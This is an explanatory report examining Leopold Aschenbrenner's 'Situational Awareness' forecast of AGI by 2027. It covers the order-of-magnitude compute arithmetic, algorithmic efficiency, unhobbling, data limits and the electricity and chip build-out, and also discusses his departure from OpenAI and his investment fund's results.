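# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness": counting orders of magnitude to AGI by 2027

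## The essay, its author and its basic terms

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, published it online in June 2024. Its central claim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". For now, AGI can be taken to mean a machine able to do the mental work people do.

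The date comes from an extrapolation. Aschenbrenner looks at how much more went into OpenAI's language model GPT-4 (2023) than into its predecessor GPT-2 (2019), assumes that growth will continue at about the same rate for another four years, and asks what a second jump of that size would bring. The extrapolation works only if companies can keep building bigger computers and bigger computers keep producing more capable models, all the way to AGI. Most disagreement about the essay concerns one of these two conditions.

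"Situational Awareness" opens with an introduction and ends with some parting thoughts. The chapters in between cover the path from GPT-4 to AGI ("Counting the OOMs"), the explosion of progress that might follow once AI does AI research, the industrial build-out ("Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster"), the security of the labs against spies, the control of systems smarter than people, the contest with China, and a government AGI project. "Counting the OOMs" makes the forecast, and "Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster" supports it with Aschenbrenner's reasons for thinking that someone will pay for the necessary computers and find the electricity to run them. The other chapters mostly deal with what would follow if the forecast were right, so a reader can reject his views on China and still accept the 2027 date.

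### Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at the top of his class at 19. As a student, he interned at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, researching long-run economic growth. He worked briefly at the FTX Future Fund, a charity that collapsed in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team, which was meant to work out how people could steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

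OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to a *Fortune* profile (Goldman, 2025), the company's official reason was that he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner replied that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers for feedback, and that this was normal practice at OpenAI. He thought the real reason was an earlier memo in which he had called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign theft. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his firing. Within weeks, the heads of the Superalignment team also left, and the team dissolved.

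The dispute does not settle how much inside knowledge went into the forecast. By his own account, Aschenbrenner used very little. He writes that the series rests on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco. His figures for past computing power come from published estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, so other people can check them. Improvements in the labs' training methods are harder to check, because the leading labs had largely stopped publishing them.

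People inside those labs did not find the argument new. One expert on AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken "common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and a former roommate of Aschenbrenner's, said the essay put into words what many researchers already felt. So the essay is a good guide to what insiders believed in 2024. But their agreement adds less support than it might seem to, because Aschenbrenner thanks several of them, including Douglas, for the discussions that formed his views.

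### Compute, orders of magnitude and scaling laws

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the next prediction. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which researchers count in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. It rises with the amount of training text and with the size of the model, because larger models need more operations for each word.

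These totals are enormous and grow quickly, so Aschenbrenner counts in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs are a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. The number of OOMs is the base-10 logarithm of the growth factor. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner reproduces Epoch AI's estimates of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, released in 2020. That is a 75-fold increase, or a little under 2 OOMs.

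OOMs simplify the arithmetic because they can be added, whereas growth factors have to be multiplied. Something that grows by half an OOM a year grows tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. Plotted in OOMs, this steady growth forms a straight line, which is what Aschenbrenner is referring to when he writes that his forecast only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph".

A scaling law connects compute to results. The result in question is usually the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text: the loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. Researchers found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. In its simplest form the curve is

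L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. (Fuller versions add a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly.) Suppose b were 0.05. Every tenfold increase in compute would then cut the loss by about 11%, for a small model and a huge one alike. A lab can therefore fit the curve on cheap models and estimate how an expensive one will turn out before paying for it. The same formula makes progress costly, because each further cut of 11% takes ten times as much compute as the one before.

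According to a second result, the Chinchilla scaling laws, labs use compute best when they increase a model's parameters and its training text in equal proportion. With a hundred times more compute, a lab should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text, so the supply of text matters to the forecast as well as the supply of chips.

These formulas predict a model's loss, but they don't specify the loss at which a model would count as AGI. A model with a lower loss is better at predicting text, which is different from being able to do a job. Aschenbrenner answers part of this worry in his notes to *Situational Awareness*. He points out that scores on practical tests also often follow smooth curves, provided researchers choose a suitable measure, and cites OpenAI's results on coding problems, which improved steadily as compute grew a millionfold. This is good evidence that more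 compute raises test scores. Concluding that models could do a researcher's work requires a further argument, for which he compares models with children at different stages of school, a comparison he calls "difficult and flawed".

### Effective compute

Labs also find better ways to train models. A method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute helps as much as tripling the compute would. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is three in this example.

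If a lab trains its next model with ten times the compute of its last one and a method three times as efficient, the new model should be about as good as one trained the old way with thirty times the compute. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the extra compute contributes 1 and the better method about 0.5, for a total of 1.5.

Effective compute is always relative to some older method, so no machine in this example carried out thirty times as many operations. An outsider can estimate the physical part from the number of chips and how long they ran. Estimates of efficiency are more prone to error, because researchers have to compare models from different years and work out how much compute each needed to reach the same score. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the compute required every eight or nine months, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming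 Artificial General Intelligence*. That comes to slightly more than 0.4 OOMs a year, close to the half an OOM that Aschenbrenner uses.

His forecast also includes "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as working through a problem step by step or running software tools. He thinks these gains are roughly as large as the others but finds them hard to express in OOMs. His OOM totals therefore leave them out and apply only to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not tuned further.

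### What counts as AGI

*Situational Awareness* uses "AGI" in several senses. The loosest is "models as smart as PhDs or experts" that people can work alongside. A few pages later, Aschenbrenner expects AGI to automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely. Near the end of the chapter, he complains that others have watered the term down and gives a stricter test, that AGI "could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer". From here on, AGI has this strict meaning.

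The choice of test affects the verdict. A model might beat people with doctorates in an examination and still be unable to do a researcher's job, which involves deciding what to try, running experiments for weeks and noticing when a result is wrong. The word "fully" also makes the test harder to pass. A system that writes nearly all of a lab's code would still fail if people had to decide what the code is for and whether the results make sense. However, the strict test does not require robotics, and Aschenbrenner accepts that society may be slow to let AI into medicine or law. He picks out AI research because he thinks systems able to do it would quickly solve whatever problems remained.

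Aschenbrenner's date for AGI is the end of 2027, which he counts as four years after GPT-4. His commitment to that date varies. He opens the chapter by calling AGI by then "strikingly plausible" and later declares "We are on course for AGI by 2027", but he also writes that the error bars are large and that progress could stall. In an addendum he puts the most likely year "later this decade or so", which, unlike the headline, allows for AGI arriving in 2029.

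### His financial stake

Aschenbrenner makes money if investors come to share his view. He founded an investment firm, also named Situational Awareness, with early backing from Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. He disclosed this on the essay's website. Goldman says the fund launched with the essay, but the firm gives September 2024 as its founding date. A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had almost all his net worth in the fund.

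Some former colleagues saw the essay as a sales pitch. Douglas took the fund as a sign of conviction, since Aschenbrenner was risking his own money on what he had written. Both can be right, because the stake is decent evidence that he believes the forecast but also gives him a reason to present it as persuasively as possible. His figures therefore need checking against sources that have no stake in the forecast.

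The fund reported returns of more than 1,000% from late 2024 to mid-2026, according to Stephen Witt's *New Yorker* profile of November 2026, as summarised in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026). By the same account, it then lost an estimated $30 billion in July 2026, the largest drawdown (fall from a peak) in hedge-fund history. Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters that the July loss was 67% of the portfolio's value and that the fund was still up 80% for the year.

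The fund's gains and its loss are both weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027. It made its money mostly on companies that supply AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that it also held CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Such businesses prosper as long as AI companies keep spending, whether or not the resulting models can do a researcher's job. One of the fund's best-looking bets, options on the chipmaker Intel, had even less to do with AGI. Intel's shares rose after the US government and then the chip designer Nvidia invested in it. The gains do suggest that Aschenbrenner saw the demand for chips and electricity earlier than most investors, which gives some support to his claims about the build-out.

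Borrowing explains most of the loss. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to press accounts collected in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). A fund that borrows three dollars for each dollar of capital holds four dollars of shares, so a 25% fall wipes out that capital. In July, memory-chip stocks fell by about 30% because traders worried about AI spending without clear returns. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to provide it, and the sales pushed prices further down. Rivals who had worked out what the fund owned bet against the same shares. The fund eventually sold most of its public portfolio to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below market value.

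This could have happened without anyone learning anything new about AI models. If Aschenbrenner had held the same shares without borrowing, he could have absorbed the losses and waited. The Free Press reported that the fund was also betting against software companies such as Salesforce, on the theory that AI would soon destroy their business. That bet depended more directly on what models can do. But share prices in any one month reflect what investors expect and how much they have borrowed, so a fund can fail in 2026 even if its forecast comes true in 2027.

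### The main positions

Four positions cover most of the debate over the forecast.

- Aschenbrenner holds that effective compute will keep growing at roughly its recent pace through 2027 and that this could well be enough for AGI, and he remains confident, having told investors in November 2026, as Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*, reported, to expect systems far beyond human ability the following year but one.
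- Some critics expect the physical build-out to stall, because the electricity, chips and money that it needs are more than even the richest companies can find in time.
- Others think that the build-out could continue and still not yield AGI, because models trained this way lack something that more compute cannot supply, a view Aschenbrenner associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.
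- A last group accepts that the trends are real but expects AGI later, and an article in Lawfare cites in its support a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating work like their own by 2060.

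## The argument for AGI by 2027, step by step

Aschenbrenner's extrapolation has five steps:

1. For more than a decade, effective compute has grown steadily. Bigger computers have added about 0.5 OOMs a year, and better algorithms about another 0.5.
2. Each extra OOM has reliably made models better.
3. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, this growth took models from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler.
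4. The trends are continuing, so another increase of about the same size is due by the end of 2027. Over the same years, unhobbling will turn chatbots into agents that can carry out long projects.
5. A second jump of that size, starting from a smart high-schooler, could plausibly reach AGI.

The comparison with schoolchildren is looser than the growth figures, which outsiders can check at least roughly. Aschenbrenner ranks each model by the age at which a child would impress people by doing the same things. GPT-2 could string together a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. GPT-3 corrected grammar, did very basic arithmetic and wrote simple marketing copy. GPT-4 wrote and debugged fairly sophisticated code and outscored the vast majority of high-school students on their own exams.

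Aschenbrenner reckoned that models were developing about three times as fast as children. Taken literally, four more years at that pace would take a model from the level of an eighteen-year-old to that of a thirty-year-old, who could well have a doctorate and some research experience. This is the intuition behind the last step, but it is only an intuition, because GPT-4 was much better than a smart high-schooler at some tasks and could not do others at all.

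### "Trust the trendline"

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner projects past progress forward using the rule "Trust the trendline". Under this rule, something that has grown at a steady rate for many years should be expected to keep growing at that rate, even if nobody can name the discovery that will sustain it. He observes that individual discoveries in AI look random and that there always seems to be an insurmountable obstacle ahead, which leads people who look only at the obstacle to keep predicting a halt. Yet overall progress has followed a straight line over the long run.

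His main example is MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems. A year later the best score was about 50%, and by the time he wrote the essay it was over 90%. For comparison, a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics had scored about 40%. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes a contest in which forecasters predicted a best score of 12.7% for June 2022, when the actual figure was 50.3%.

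However, the MATH paper had also extrapolated a trend. It said that bigger budgets and more parameters would be impractical "if scaling trends continue", and that progress would probably need new algorithms. The 50% score came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which answered each problem 64 times and took the most common answer. So better methods explain part of the surprise, and extrapolating from model size alone would have missed them. This fits Aschenbrenner's wider argument, which treats better methods as a separate trend. But anyone who follows his rule still has to choose which trend to extrapolate.

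Forecasters don't always underestimate progress. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for the following summer, and the best model's score on MATH, 69.6%, was slightly below his median. In the original contest, progress was also slower than forecasters expected on a test of how well image classifiers handle deliberately altered pictures. But the contest's forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, two years in a row.

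Aschenbrenner's other example is a wager by the economist Bryan Caplan. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that AI would not master his exams by January 2029. For Barnett to win, according to Caplan's *AI Bet!*, an AI must get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Two months later GPT-4 came out and scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class.

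The essay prematurely describes this as Caplan losing the bet. GPT-4 had taken one exam, and in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan declined to concede, giving himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. But he did give up the reasoning behind the bet. He had started from the view that at least 95% of new technologies overpromise, and now wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me."

Aschenbrenner concludes from cases like these that you should "never bet against deep learning". In a note on algorithms, he adds that after more than a decade of steady improvement, the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks it will suddenly stop. That is a reasonable default when a trend is long and its cause is still operating, but a critic who can point to a particular cause that is about to run out has less to prove.

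### The count

The table gives his estimates for the two periods.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs (best guess about 2) |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs (best guess about 5) |
| Unhobbling (not in the total) | From base model to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

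For training compute, *Situational Awareness* relies on Epoch AI's estimates, which put GPT-4 at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing by GPT-2's 4 × 10²¹ gives a factor of 2,000 to 10,000, or 3.3 to 4 OOMs, though Aschenbrenner states the range as 3,000 to 10,000. Over the past decade and a half, the compute used to train leading models has grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year. Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, delivered only 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade even at its best. Most of the difference comes from companies spending more to buy far more chips, and the rest comes from chips designed for AI.

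The best evidence on algorithmic progress comes from ImageNet, a standard test in which a program recognises what is in a photograph. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) measured how much less compute a model needed in 2021 than in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, and found a gain of about 0.5 OOMs a year. Epoch AI's similar estimate for language models, which covers 2012 to 2023, has wider error bars.

Four years at that rate would be 2 OOMs. Aschenbrenner allows for as little as 1 OOM between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, and GPT-4 finished training in 2022. That leaves only about two years when OpenAI was adding better methods.

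He checks this against prices. GPT-4 cost customers about as much at launch as GPT-3 had. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a model's parameter count grows by half as many OOMs as its effective compute, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its parameter count. Suppose effective compute rose by 4 OOMs. Running costs should then have risen by 2, but they stayed flat, so better algorithms must have offset those 2 OOMs, half of the total increase. He calls the calculation naive because some tricks make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train.

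The same reservation applies to his most dramatic figure, that the cost of scoring 50% on MATH fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. He bases this on estimates that GPT-4 was 20 times cheaper than Minerva for this purpose and that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was 30 times cheaper than GPT-4. Those estimates multiply to 600. They also concern the cost of using models, whereas the forecast depends on the cost of training them.

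### Four OOMs or five?

The essay's headline prediction is that effective compute will grow 100,000-fold, or 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), in the four years after GPT-4. But two trends of 0.5 OOMs a year add up to only 4 OOMs in four years, a factor of 10,000. There are two ways to account for the missing OOM.

| Assumption | Compute | Algorithms | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends, four years | 2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 10,000-fold |
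| Above-trend spending, four years | 3 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 100,000-fold |
| Both trends from August 2022 | 2.7 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 5.3 OOMs | about 200,000-fold |

One is to assume that companies spend faster than the trend. Adding 3 OOMs of compute in four years means multiplying compute by 5.6 every year, compared with 3.2 on the trend. Aschenbrenner considers 2 OOMs by the end of 2027 "very likely", but he calls 3 OOMs, which would take a cluster costing over $100 billion, only "plausible". On this reading, his best guess for the total includes the 3 OOMs he is less sure of.

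The other is to count from an earlier date. In the notes to the chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner dates GPT-4 to August 2022, when it finished training, and extends the trend from there. That leaves five years and four months until the end of 2027, enough for compute alone to grow by 2.7 OOMs. This may be what he means when, in the chapter on the intelligence explosion, he expects the training clusters of 2027 to be "approaching ~3 OOMs larger". But the second jump then takes over five years, so it no longer repeats the first at the same speed.

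The difference matters because 4 OOMs is less than even the low estimate of 4.5 for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If growth stays on trend and the count starts at the end of 2023, the fifth OOM arrives at the end of 2028. A year's delay would hardly weaken the larger argument, but it would make the 2027 date wrong.

To show what 5 OOMs would mean, he supposes that GPT-4 took three months to train and calculates that a leading lab in 2027 could train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, which is close to the 100,000-fold increase that 5 OOMs represents. A lab could not divide the work so finely, and he suggests that training 1,440 such models in a day is more realistic. Physical compute supplies only part of this speed-up. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Microsoft's Fairwater site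 in Atlanta could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. Reaching his figure would take both bigger sites and better algorithms.

### Unhobbling

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a language model to work through a problem step by step, let existing models solve much harder problems. Aschenbrenner estimates that on mathematics and reasoning the gain was equivalent to more than ten times the effective compute. He compares the way people used models until recently to making a person answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind, which would usually be wrong.

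He gives several other examples of unhobbling. After OpenAI trained a small model on people's ratings of its answers, raters liked it as much as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. Scaffolding is software that has a model draw up a plan, propose several solutions and criticise them. With scaffolding, GPT-3.5 beat plain GPT-4 on a set of coding problems, and GPT-4's score on real software-engineering tasks rose from about 2% to between 14% and 23%. The amount of text a model can take in at once has also grown, from about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-3 to over a million for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a dictionary and grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Gemini learned to translate into it.

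METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made perhaps the most useful comparison, because it kept the base model the same. On METR's tests of independent work, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. The version OpenAI released succeeded 20% of the time, and later tuning, better tools and scaffolding raised this to nearly 40%.

These examples suggest why Aschenbrenner leaves unhobbling out of his OOM totals, although he promises at the start of the chapter to count it. The same technique can be worth a factor of 100 when people rate answers, but much less on a coding test. Epoch AI's survey of such techniques found typical gains of 5 to 30 times, or 0.7 to 1.5 OOMs, and nobody knows how much the gains overlap when a developer uses several techniques together.

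The omission makes the total a conservative estimate, but it also leaves a crucial part of the forecast unquantified. More effective compute produces a better base model. For that model to do a researcher's job, developers would also have to enable it to absorb a company's documents and history as a new employee does, operate a computer, and work on one problem for weeks. Aschenbrenner expects all of this by 2027, perhaps with base models not much better than GPT-4. He accepts that it might not happen, which would leave "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

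### More time to think

Of these changes, working for longer is the one Aschenbrenner comes closest to measuring. He treats each token a model produces while working on a problem as a word in a person's internal monologue. He converts tokens into working time by assuming that people think at about 100 tokens a minute and work 40 hours a week.

| Tokens spent on a problem | Equivalent human effort | Increase in test-time compute |
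|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | Where ChatGPT stood in mid-2024 |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 OOM |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 OOMs |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 OOMs |
| Millions | Several months | 4 OOMs |

Even a clever scientist would never make a breakthrough if they could think about a problem for only five minutes. Aschenbrenner argues that models would become far more capable if they could make good use of millions of tokens, even if the quality of each token stayed the same.

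To estimate how much training compute this is equivalent to, he uses a tradeoff measured in a board game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, and they searched through possible continuations before each move. Jones then varied the amount of search. On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

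Fifteen is about 1.2 OOMs, so in Hex 1 OOM of training compute replaces about 1.2 OOMs of test-time compute. At that rate, 4 OOMs of extra test-time compute would replace 4 ÷ 1.2 = 3.3 OOMs of training compute. Aschenbrenner rounds this to 3 and compares it, very roughly, with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Unlocking test-time compute would provide that gain without training a new model.

He says only that this would follow if language models behaved like the Hex players, and there are reasons to doubt they would. Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512, a range of 2.7 OOMs, so the inference goes well beyond what the experiment covered. Any one network's play also stopped improving once its search was large enough. Hex has fixed rules and a definite winner, so it is much easier to tell whether a line of play is working than whether a research idea is. The experiment is good evidence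 that the two kinds of compute can substitute for each other, but the figure of 3 OOMs is little more than a guess.

Developers in 2024 could not simply leave a model running for longer, because it eventually got stuck or strayed from the task. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the training data. The internet contains very few records of everything a person thought during a month's work on a project, so models had little chance to learn how to plan such work or recover from mistakes. He suspects that a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success, might be enough to teach models these skills.

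### The data wall

Labs also need enough text to train these larger models. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the internet, contains more than 100 trillion, but fairly simple deduplication leaves about 30 trillion. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with a hundred times Llama 3's compute would need ten times its text, or 150 trillion tokens, five times what remains of Common Crawl. Labs can reuse text, but according to research Aschenbrenner cites, the benefit rapidly disappears after about 16 repetitions.

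Aschenbrenner writes that without a new approach, progress would plateau despite the massive investment. He is optimistic mainly because models learn wastefully. A model in training skims a mathematics textbook once, whereas a student reads a few pages, thinks about them, discusses them with friends, and tries problems until the idea makes sense. Models would learn more from the same book if labs could get them to do something similar.

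Aschenbrenner cites the Go program AlphaGo as a precedent. It first learned by imitating human experts, then became better than any human by playing millions of games against itself, which produced its own training data. Finding an equivalent for language models was still an open research problem in 2024, although people inside the labs seemed confident. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that a shortage of data would not stop progress.

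The supply may also be larger than Common Crawl suggests. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimates that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available by 2030, counting images, video and audio. Even the low figure would allow a training run of 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 3,000 times GPT-4's. This increase of 3.5 OOMs is more than the 2 to 3 OOMs of training compute in the forecast for 2027. Such a run would depend on images, video and audio being a good substitute for text, and on labs being able to obtain them.

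Aschenbrenner concludes that data widens the error bars in both directions. He sees "a very real chance" that progress stalls, in which case language models might matter as much as the internet did without leading to AGI. But a lab might also find a way to produce excellent training data and progress faster than the trend.

### "This decade or bust"

In an addendum, Aschenbrenner explains why he no longer thinks it is arbitrary to single out this decade. He used to think that because nobody knows what AGI requires, the probability of its arrival should be spread thinly over many years. He now thinks it should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute, and he expects effective compute to grow by unusually many of them before the early 2030s, with more than 10 this decade.

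After that he expects progress to be slow. A training cluster costing $1 trillion is about as much as companies or countries can afford, so spending could then grow only as fast as the economy, at around 2% a year. Chip designers will have finished specialising their chips for AI. Progress in algorithms should slow as well, because the easiest improvements will be gone and most of the talented people will already be working on them, although he is least certain about this. Critics who expect an earlier slowdown are making the same kind of argument, but disagree with him about when it will happen.

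To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose AGI needs between 0 and 16 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4 had, with every value equally likely. Suppose effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year for eight years and by 2 OOMs a decade after that. AGI then has a 50% chance of arriving in the first eight years, or about 6% a year. The other 50% is spread over the following forty years, at little more than 1% a year.

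This is how he can call late this decade the most likely time for AGI while allowing that it may be a long way off. It also makes the date very sensitive to how many OOMs a person thinks AGI requires. In the same example, someone should expect AGI around 2028 if they think it takes 5 more OOMs than GPT-4, but in the early 2050s if they think it takes 12.

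## The trillion-dollar cluster and whether the build-out has kept pace

A training cluster is a group of chips connected so that they can work on one model. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner starts with the cluster that trained GPT-4 and projects tenfold growth (1 OOM) every two years, following the trend in training compute. He measures cluster size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

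| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | A large nuclear reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity |

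The first row comes from outside estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, equivalent to roughly 10,000 H100s. At $25,000 each, the H100s would cost $250 million, and Aschenbrenner assumes that the rest of the cluster costs another $250 million. At the same price per chip, the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion. He gets to $1 trillion by assuming that computing power per dollar improves by about 35% a year, or fivefold in five to six years.

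He allows 1 kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent, including cooling and networking. A 100 GW cluster running continuously for a year would use 876 terawatt-hours (TWh). The United States produces about 4,250 TWh a year, so the cluster would need 21% of that output.

Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing about $100 billion, or less, would be enough for AGI. That cost falls between the 2026 and 2028 rows. The trillion-dollar cluster was for training superintelligence, or for AGI if that proved harder than he expected. His AGI forecast could therefore still be right if the build-out stopped well short of 100 GW.

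His second table covers annual global investment in AI computing, including chips that run finished models for customers. He assumes this total doubles every year. The largest cluster grows faster in his projection, about threefold a year, because he expects a few leading labs to take a rising share of the chips.

| Year | AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | AI power compared with US electricity production | Share of TSMC's leading-edge chip production |
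|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | Four times 2024 capacity |

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. The electricity column gives AI's worldwide power use as a percentage of US electricity production, so the 100% for 2030 does not mean that AI would use all the electricity produced in the United States.

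### Why he thought it was feasible

Companies will keep investing on this scale only if they expect AI to earn the money back. OpenAI's annualized revenue reportedly doubled in six months, from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. Aschenbrenner assumed that doubling would continue, and projected $10 billion by early 2025 and a big technology company with $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 20 months (3.3 doublings), so $10 billion in early 2025 would become $100 billion in autumn 2026, slightly later than he projected. Starting from OpenAI's reported $2 billion in February 2024 moves the date to December 2026.

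To show that $100 billion was within reach, he pointed to the 350 million paying subscribers of Microsoft Office. If a third of them paid $100 a month for an AI add-on, Microsoft would collect $140 billion a year.

He also compared the spending with earlier investment booms. He expected AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3% of US GDP. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at only 0.4%. But British railway companies invested about 40% of a year's GDP between 1841 and 1850, or about 4% a year. Telecoms companies spent nearly $1 trillion in today's money on internet infrastructure between 1996 and 2001. These cases show that an economy can put this much money into one industry, though he does not mention that both booms ended in crashes.

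Aschenbrenner considered electricity the biggest physical constraint. US generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and a new nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He proposed natural gas instead. The shale fields around Pennsylvania alone produced 36 billion cubic feet a day, enough to generate 150 to 250 GW depending on the type of plant. He calculated that a 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. His own figures for gas output imply 1,440 to 2,400 wells, or 12 to 20 months of drilling, which is still quick. He expected building enough turbines to be harder, but thought that $100 billion would pay for the power plants and that an efficient one takes about two years to build.

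Chips worried him less, because AI used under 10% of TSMC's leading-edge production and could take capacity from other products, such as smartphones. The immediate bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects memory to the processor. He estimated that by 2030 TSMC would need dozens of new factories at about $20 billion each, and that memory and packaging could bring the total to over $1 trillion.

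### The speed of permits and people

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated how much else would have to change. In Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), she argued that nobody can ramp up production of one advanced product without ramping up production of every component in it, so a 100 GW cluster would mean changing the entire world economy. She said this would take plans, approvals and workers, and that anything people have to do is slow. She cited CERN, the European physics laboratory, which spent years and $20 million just planning its next collider. She dismissed the idea that anyone could build such a cluster and a robot workforce within six years.

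Her objection applies more to 2030 than to 2027. She agreed with Aschenbrenner that AI would soon outsmart people, but disagreed with him about the explosive progress he expected afterwards.

At the 1 GW scale, companies have built much faster than the CERN example suggests. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began clearing land for a data centre in Memphis in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the site had 239 MW of computing hardware running by October and 946 MW by the following June. To get power quickly, the company put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Amazon took longer in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the first land clearing there to February 2024 and the first gigawatt to October 2026.

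Her point about components has held up better. Companies turned to gas, as Aschenbrenner predicted, and Meta ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) reports that waiting times for the largest turbines had reached six years, three times as long as he allowed for building a whole plant. Memory and packaging are scarce too. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. So far, companies have found ways around these shortages. But a 100 GW cluster would be 80 times the size of the largest site now operating, and nobody has tried to build one yet.

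### An audit after one year

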